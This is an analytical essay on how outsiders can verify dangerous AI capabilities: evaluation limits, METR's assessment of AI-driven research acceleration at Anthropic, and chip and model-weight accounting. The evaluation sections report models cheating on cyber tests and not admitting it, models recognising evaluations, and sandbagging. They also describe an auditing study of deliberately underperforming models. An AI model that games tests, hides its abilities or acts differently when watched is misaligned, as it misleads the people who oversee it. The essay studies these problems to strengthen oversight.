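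The numbers are only illustrative. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out how sensitive existing evaluations by Apollo Research and METR are. Real tests can also overstate a model's ability. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, some of them by looking up answers online. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its result before they count it as evidence of skill.

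### The surprise of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Two months later, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead.

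A regulator relying on that trend might have set an alert threshold to give twelve months of warning. With a model seven months ahead of schedule, the regulator would have had only five months, or none at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model could write exploits, which turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI had no sufficiently difficult benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at the flaws companies had found. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But spending on finding flaws had also surged, with Anthropic's programme providing up to $100 million in credits. At curl, a heavily checked software project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding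 flaws and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview was unclear.

The choice of tests caused further confusion. Some people compared GPT-5.5 with a version of Mythos Preview from earlier in its training, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic provided in April. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference. An inspector who had tested only the earlier version could have done everything correctly and still reported no unusual jump.

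AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. But AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. A regulator would have needed to know this to apply a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level.

Some warning signs preceded Claude Mythos. IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to models' hacking skills throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos fit the trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, though he considers the renewed ability to build larger models a break in itself. If he is right, outsiders who knew the model's size would have been less surprised, which is a good reason to examine compute records and test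 scores together.

### Why a low score does not rule out a capability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better elicitation.

GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws in its first test. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. Pimpale and colleagues describe a smaller gap. With their simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 33% of a set of software repairs, while the best public system using the model completed 62%. Both examples are from 2024, but techUK, a trade association, says that AISI's later report on AI trends still found that such tools were a key factor in raising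 performance. Someone may also fine-tune a model after the test and give it skills the testers never saw.

Too few attempts can also make a model look safe. A model that succeeds 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes. Even then, the result would apply only to that task with those tools.

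Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they take environmental samples. A particle of uranium enriched to 60% is strong evidence of enrichment, but a clean sample doesn't rule it out. Inspectors can also weigh the declared material and check it against the records, but AI testers have no equivalent because nobody knows in advance how much a model should be able to do.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, compared with 5% to 24% of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. These figures don't show that the suspicion changed the models' behaviour, but they weaken the assumption that a model will act in real use as it did in the test. In another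 case, described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 concluded that its targets were simulated even when AISI gave it evidence that they were real.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found examples of this in its tests of Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report on how well oversight would work as models become more capable, and how it could weaken.

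### Fine-tuning, access and safety margins

One way to deal with sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on the test task before measuring its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform in tests. The other had to work out which ones. When it wasn't allowed to train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

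Fine-tuning restored hidden ability much better than it identified the models hiding it. After training on one correct example of the task, every underperforming model showed its full ability. But some honest models improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging, and the testers still classified only two of the five models correctly. This matters less to a verifier who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, because the higher score is the useful one whether or not the model was sandbagging.

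These results may not carry over to a model that develops sandbagging on its own. Taylor and colleagues caution that ability hidden through deliberate training may be easier to recover. They also used tasks with clear right answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't provide correct examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Fine-tuning is therefore most convincing as a test of skills that people already have.

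Evaluators also need deeper access than ordinary customers get. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the model's safeguards refused some requests or passed them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this switch affected about 8% of tasks in one widely used index. If testers count a refusal as a failure, their score partly measures the safeguards and may understate what the model could do without them. The same article says that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

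AISI could test Mythos 5 only because it has voluntary agreements with the leading developers. A developer can also restrict access. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily limited AISI's access, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. At a minimum, an evaluator looking for an approaching capability would need a version without refusals, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time to use both properly. The contest gives some evidence that fine-tuning helps, since testers who had missed an underperforming model caught it once they could train the models. Such access also creates risks for the developer, because a version without safeguards is more dangerous if stolen. The evaluator would still need proof that it had received the right model.

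Developers need a safety margin to account for the remaining uncertainty. In the earlier hypothetical, the danger began at 80 points and the developer set its alert threshold at 60, assuming that its tests measured the model's full ability. If better tools could add 29 points, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold would have to fall to 31. Even that might not be enough. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a dangerous capability could appear at the same time as the lesser skills that were supposed to provide early warning.

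An alert threshold of 31 would also flag many harmless models. A regulator could let a developer use a higher threshold if outside testers, with full access and a substantial budget, had tried to beat the developer's own scores and gained only a few points. This would give the developer a reason to elicit its models' abilities thoroughly, since weak testing would leave it with the lower threshold.

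## Can outsiders tell when AI is speeding up AI research?

Models could start to improve faster if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, such as writing code, designing experiments and improving training methods. An alert threshold would then give less warning. Better training methods improve most skills at once, including hacking and biology, so the warning time would shorten for all of them.

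Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away at the old pace. If research doubles in speed and stays there, the capability is 12 months away. If the pace instead keeps growing after that, doubling again over the following year, the capability is about 9 months away. Compute thresholds would also go out of date sooner. In the earlier example, the compute needed for a capability fell below the EU's threshold in about 25 months. At twice the pace, that would take under 13 months.

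### What companies measure

Code is the easiest thing to count. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. On that assumption, every economic model he used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

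Making coding much faster may speed up research by much less. Suppose a team needs ten days to test an idea: four to write the code and six to run the experiment. If coding becomes eight times as fast, the test still takes six and a half days, so research goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's contribution, so an outsider would want people to rate a sample of the same work. The percentage doesn't show how important the work was. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts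 of training.

Outsiders don't need company records to test how efficiently a released model chooses experiments. But such a test measures what the model could contribute to research. The company may use the model for much less, or may have a better one that it hasn't released.

Companies also ask their staff how much more productive AI makes them. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.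 METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

A verifier can also measure how fast models improve, using an index of benchmark scores, without examining how the research is done. This captures any acceleration but doesn't reveal the cause. Epoch AI, for example, attributed the acceleration it found in April 2026 to reasoning models, which people could have developed without help from AI.

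### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the closest real case so far of an outside check before a threshold is reached. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes two years of progress possible in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same.)

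METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes their list of what they could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, the history of improvements in training methods, headcount, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for METR. This probably improved the assessment, but an inspector who relies on the inspected company to collect the data can't be sure of seeing all of it.

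METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Within that range, a capability 24 months away at the old pace could be 8 to 18 months away.

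METR's finding of an acceleration depended on scores for three internal models that the public had never used. They were better than anything Anthropic had released, and their training had ended between July and October. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no other change in pace. Even a careful outsider with only public scores could therefore have missed the acceleration. Anthropic's own estimate, in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included newer internal models.

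METR identified the cause largely by ruling out others. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. This kind of argument can fail if there is a cause nobody thought of. An experiment in which some teams worked without AI for a few weeks would be more convincing, but it would slow down a company in a race.

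The estimate could be too high or too low. METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated real-world effects. The result is probably a better guide to hacking than to laboratory biology, because a computer can often check whether a break-in worked.

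METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose the cuts and say that its findings depended on the missing material. It conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement far more than was ideal.

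Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

Nuclear inspectors also keep a plant's secrets, but they enter under a treaty and report to a board of governments that can refer a state to the Security Council. METR entered by invitation and could do little with its findings except publish what Anthropic allowed. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

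METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, comparing the public version with a private one and other unpublished data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV reports. Readers of the public version had no way to notice the understatement. Anthropic may still have been right in August to say that the pace had not doubled, since progress could have been faster than the report suggested but still less than twice the old rate.

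### A threshold crossed by forecast

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

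Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| Early November | First amendment to its share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
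| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met the threshold |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because the safety document assesses only Claude Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus gives a forecast for Anthropic's research as a whole. In the second amendment, Anthropic explained that its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. Rodriguez says that Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reached this threshold.

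A threshold that required an observed doubling would give a developer less time to take precautions than one based on a forecast, because a change of pace takes time to show. Suppose an index that was rising by 14 points a year starts rising by 28. After a month, the best model would be only about 1.2 points above the old trend. Record-setting models have strayed from Epoch AI's trend line by up to about 2.2 points, so the change would take about two months to stand out from ordinary variation. A cautious developer would probably then wait for a second model to confirm it.

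A threshold based on observation also needs a standard of proof. METR's index result of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, falls just short of a doubling. If the policy required near-certainty, Anthropic could wait until the lower end of the range had passed 2. If the policy applied whenever the company could not rule out a doubling, it would already apply, because the upper end is above 2.

The measured speedup also depends on the baseline period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the pace between 2018 and 2024, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos*. If the fastest sustained progress between 2018 and 2024 was 20% faster than progress in METR's period, a doubling by METR's measure would be only about a 1.7-fold increase under the policy.

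Very few people can test Anthropic's forecast. METR saw forecasts for a future model and could compare them with the finished model if Anthropic let it return. A regulator or a rival government has only the announcement. In the prospectus passage, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to be, or by when.

Outsiders also have to consider the developer's motives. A company that wants to avoid new duties may forecast too little progress, while one about to sell shares may benefit from forecasting a lot. HeadTopics reports that, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, accused the company of using safety to attract investors, employees and the public. But Anthropic's announcement also committed the company to precautions, which makes it less likely to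 have been mere advertising.

To deal with both motives, a verifier could require developers to deposit dated, numerical forecasts with an independent body, then compare the forecasts with later results. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too low would have to use a wider safety margin. The IAEA's conversion times are also forecasts, but the agency applies the same times to every state, and outside specialists can check the physics and engineering behind them. Anthropic's forecast concerns its own research and rests on data it keeps secret.

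### What developers would have to disclose

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published proposals for more disclosure in August 2026. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, list five kinds of information that outsiders need:

- how AI progress works in general
- how well AI can do particular research tasks
- how far each company has automated its research
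- how companies manage the risks of automation, and what incidents they have had
- which values and principles companies train their models to follow

The law requires companies to disclose very little of this information. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish all five kinds voluntarily, but they want Congress to require only the last two and to protect whistleblowers. Under this plan, each company could still decide whether to publish the pace of its progress, which METR spent eleven weeks trying to measure.

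Fist and colleagues consider the commercial and security concerns manageable because most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-wide technical measures. They do not completely disagree with McCandlish, who worries about a roadmap. They would also keep some major breakthroughs private, and Anthropic let METR publish its estimate of the speed-up. A company could disclose how fast its models are improving without revealing its methods, but outsiders would then have trouble judging whether AI was the cause.

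The institute also wants the United States to prepare for "pacing" in case it becomes necessary. The first step would be to set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded one would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm, especially if the government regulated badly.

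They also describe two bills in Congress that cover models used only inside a company, where much automated research takes place. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, a developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. The developer would also periodically send the Department of Commerce a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of these duties specifically requires figures on the pace of progress.

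The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closer. One provision would require a report on an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development. But the phrase "when unprompted" could exclude the acceleration at Anthropic, where most of the gain came from researchers prompting models to assist them. The requirement would also apply only after a model has shown the ability, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast.

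The FRONTIER Act's sponsor has since revised the bill, which had not become law by 4 December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### How much does automation speed up progress?

Automated research might matter less than METR's estimate suggests. Fist and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but find it less clear how much automation will speed up gains in AI capabilities or whether it will pose severe risks.

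Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee expressing his own views, describes two objections from the sceptics David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They objected that the public report lacked empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's progress seemed to come from spending on compute, which was growing even faster. METR's evidence addresses only part of the second objection. If training compute did not start growing faster, it can't explain why progress sped up, but it may still account for much of the progress. Greater use of AI in research and greater spending on compute also overlap as explanations, because a company that uses more AI in its research has to buy more computing power to run it.

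According to the essay, AI researchers have long used AI to improve AI, and the danger lies in letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A verifier who agreed would look mainly at who makes the decisions in a laboratory. That is worth checking, but faster research shortens the warning time even if people make every decision.

Observers disagree most about what happens next. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of them changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident. Forecasters have also predicted too little acceleration. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt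 had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

It would take months to answer the question from test scores. Suppose the index now rises by 28 points a year. In six months it will gain 14 points if that pace holds, and nearly 17 if the pace is doubling every year. That difference of less than 3 points is only slightly larger than the ordinary variation between models. At the end of those six months, a capability that was 24 months away at the old pace would be six months away in the first case and about three in the second.

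## Can chips or model weights be accounted for like nuclear material?

No matter how fast research becomes, a developer needs chips to train a model and a copy of its weights to run it. If inspectors could account for either the way they account for plutonium, they might notice a dangerous programme without first measuring how capable its models are.

Chips and weights share only some of the properties that make plutonium and highly enriched uranium suitable for accounting:

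| Property | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Partly; few factories make them, but output keeps growing | Not after the first copy |
| Countable | Yes, with measurement error in large plants | Yes, one by one | Only the copies that somebody shows the inspector |
| Necessary | For every bomb | For training a frontier model, in numbers that fall as methods improve | For running that model, though a rival can train its own |
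| Hard to copy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detectable from outside | Sometimes, through radiation or stray particles | Large clusters, through buildings and power use | No |

Chips are better candidates than model weights, but in one respect a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Training doesn't use it up, and the same chip can run a chatbot and later train a hacking model. Inspectors with a complete inventory would therefore know what a developer could do, but they would need other methods to find out what the chips are computing.

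### Counting chips

Several companies handle an AI chip before it is used for training. A company such as Nvidia or Huawei designs it, a TSMC, Intel or SMIC factory makes it, and another firm may assemble and test it. A manufacturer then builds it into a server for a data centre. A registry would record each transfer under the chip's serial number, along with the owner and the declared location.

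Inspectors can use the chip itself to help confirm its entry. Many recent AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to answer a challenge in a way that no other chip can. An inspector who sends the challenge doesn't have to trust a printed label, which a smuggler could replace.

With such a registry, the nuclear inspectors' equation works well. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000, sells 1,000 and ends with 23,940:

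20,000 + 5,000 − 1,000 − 23,940 = 60 chips missing

In a reprocessing plant, a small discrepancy could easily be measurement error. Here, 60 chips with known serial numbers are missing, and the operator has to say where they went. The most likely answer is that they broke. The registry would have to require operators to hand in broken chips or destroy them in front of an inspector. Otherwise, reporting a working chip as broken would become the easiest way to remove it from the registry.

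Inspectors could also use the formula for sampling nuclear stores to decide how many chips to check. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 registered chips are missing, checking about 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding that at least one is missing. The same chance requires about 2,280 checks if 100 are missing, and about 20,600 if only 10 are.

Deciding how many missing chips should worry them is harder. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 1,000 chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days but would need nearly eight years for 10²⁶. Chips have no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, because a small number can do the same work as a large number if they run for long enough.

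### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't visit every data centre often, so several proposals would have chips confirm their location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

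Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the owner says a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If it is, its reply could arrive in as little as 3 milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server and can't be in Shenzhen. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in either city, because a congested line could also delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur that long.

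Companies already use the technique commercially, and researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could route location signals through other networks or switch them off. Rerouting would not work well against this method, because a detour adds delay and makes the chip look further away. Extracting the secret key and installing it in a computer in Malaysia would work better, so the method depends on how well the key is protected. Switching the signal off is simple, so inspectors would have to treat a chip that stops responding much as they treat a broken seal, as a reason to inspect in person.

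Hoefer also points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, which supports tracking, accepts that location data alone cannot fully show how a buyer uses a chip. It recommends that the government combine this data with information about ownership, management and access to the data centre. But tracking would supplement inspections that, according to the article, have historically covered less than 1% of goods, with a single US export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, so even an imperfect remote check would be a large improvement.

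### American rules in December 2026

The United States does not yet require exported chips to verify their location, but Congress is close to changing this. The Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026).

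How much can be verified depends on which method the government chooses. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips. An attestation is only the company's word, so a rule that relied on them would add little verification.

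The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing.

The last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Two days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done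 every year for half a century.

One export rule already in force depends on who uses the chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. At the speed used above, that many chips would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule applies well below the scale of a frontier training run.

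The licence requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If a data centre won't supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it. The resulting records are useful, but most of the information in them comes from the data centres themselves.

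All these measures concern exports, so they would tell Washington something about American chips abroad and tell Beijing nothing about American chips at home.

### A registry that rivals share

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a chip registry that would inform both the US and Chinese governments. In the scenario, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarises the scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

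Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell. Data centres would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and let auditors confirm what code they run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

The scenario's forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. The registry would leave out ordinary devices. The forecasters estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

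If a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days. The forecasters calculate that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to achieve both an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage over its rival. That may be right, but a model could become dangerously good at hacking long before then. Like the accounts of a large reprocessing plant, a registry accurate to within a percent or two can miss enough for several dangerous projects.

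Several readers called the plan an "Orwellian dystopia" or "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, pharmacies enter each sale in a database, and most people who don't make or sell the drugs hardly notice. He expects the chip rules to raise prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year. He admits that doctors and patients find the drug rules extremely burdensome, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

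The comparison with pharmacies is a good answer to the fear that a registry would monitor ordinary people, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and isn't used in consumer laptops. It works less well for the plan's stronger powers. No foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy, and an auditor who confirms what code a data centre runs may learn its customers' trade secrets, which pharmacy records don't contain. These powers give companies and governments more reason to object than private citizens have.

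### Why stolen weights leave no gap in the accounts

A model's weights are a file, and copying a file leaves the original where it was. Suppose a company holds three copies of its best model on Monday. On Wednesday an employee sends one to a foreign intelligence service. On Friday an auditor counts the copies:

3 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 0

Accounts of model weights would still balance after a theft, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Nuclear accountancy depends on a kilogram of plutonium being in only one place at a time. Inspectors who lose track of uranium, as they have in Iran, can therefore find it and measure it again. But if they lost track of a model for a month and then found its weights where they should be, they wouldn't know how many copies somebody had made in the meantime.

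Inspectors can still identify weights, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one weight gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A developer could therefore register a model's hash without revealing anything about the model. An evaluator who later received the model could recalculate the hash to confirm that it was the registered file, which would partly solve the problem of testing the wrong model.

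A hash can't show whether a developer has unregistered files. It is also an unreliable way to recognise a model, because another minute of training, or rounding the weights to save space, changes the hash but barely changes how the model behaves. A thief could therefore make a trivial change to a stolen copy so that its hash no longer matches the original's.

Custody rules aim to stop copies from leaving in the first place. A company can keep the weights encrypted except while the chips are using them, require two people to approve every transfer and log each access. It can also cap the rate at which data leaves the building. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one terabyte is a reasonable round figure:

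time to leave = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ speed of the connection

At 1 gigabit per second, copying out a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives security staff a good chance of noticing. Compressing each of the 400 billion weights to half a byte would cut that to about 19 days, with some loss of quality.

A cap of 1 megabit per second suits a site that only trains models. At 100 tokens a second for each user, it would let a data centre that serves the public answer only about 300 users at a time. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out in a pocket, so guards would have to search people.

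Governments have shown little interest in controlling model weights themselves. In November 2026, a US rule removed the export control on weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. The control had never been enforced.

### What inspectors can learn from the weights

An inspector with access to the weights file can count the model's parameters and see its design. If she also knows how much data went into training, she can estimate the compute used and compare it with the developer's declaration. She can also compare the weights with those of another model, since a fine-tuned model usually stays numerically close to the one it came from. This could expose a developer that declared a modified model as new or a new one as modified.

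An inspector can't tell what a model can do by reading its weights. Two files of the same size and design may hold a harmless model and a very dangerous one, and she has to run and test them to find out which is which. Having the weights at least gives her the deep access that these tests need.

Weights are also a late indicator. There are none to inspect before training starts. Once it starts, the file is already full size, though the numbers in it are random, so an inspector can't tell from its size how far training has progressed.

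### Distillation and open weights

An ability can also leave a laboratory without the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company collects a million answers of 2,000 tokens each, 2 billion tokens in all, and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on them. The student has already been through pre-training, so by the usual formula the extra work is

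6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

or about 1/28,000 of the EU's threshold. The answers fill roughly 8 gigabytes, which would pass through the 1-megabit connection in under 18 hours. Often nobody has to smuggle them out, because the teacher's owner sells answers to anyone who pays. The student usually remains weaker than its teacher and learns mainly what the questions covered, but a verifier who was looking for a large training run would find none.

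Open-weight release spreads abilities more completely. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify them, and custody rules no longer apply. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

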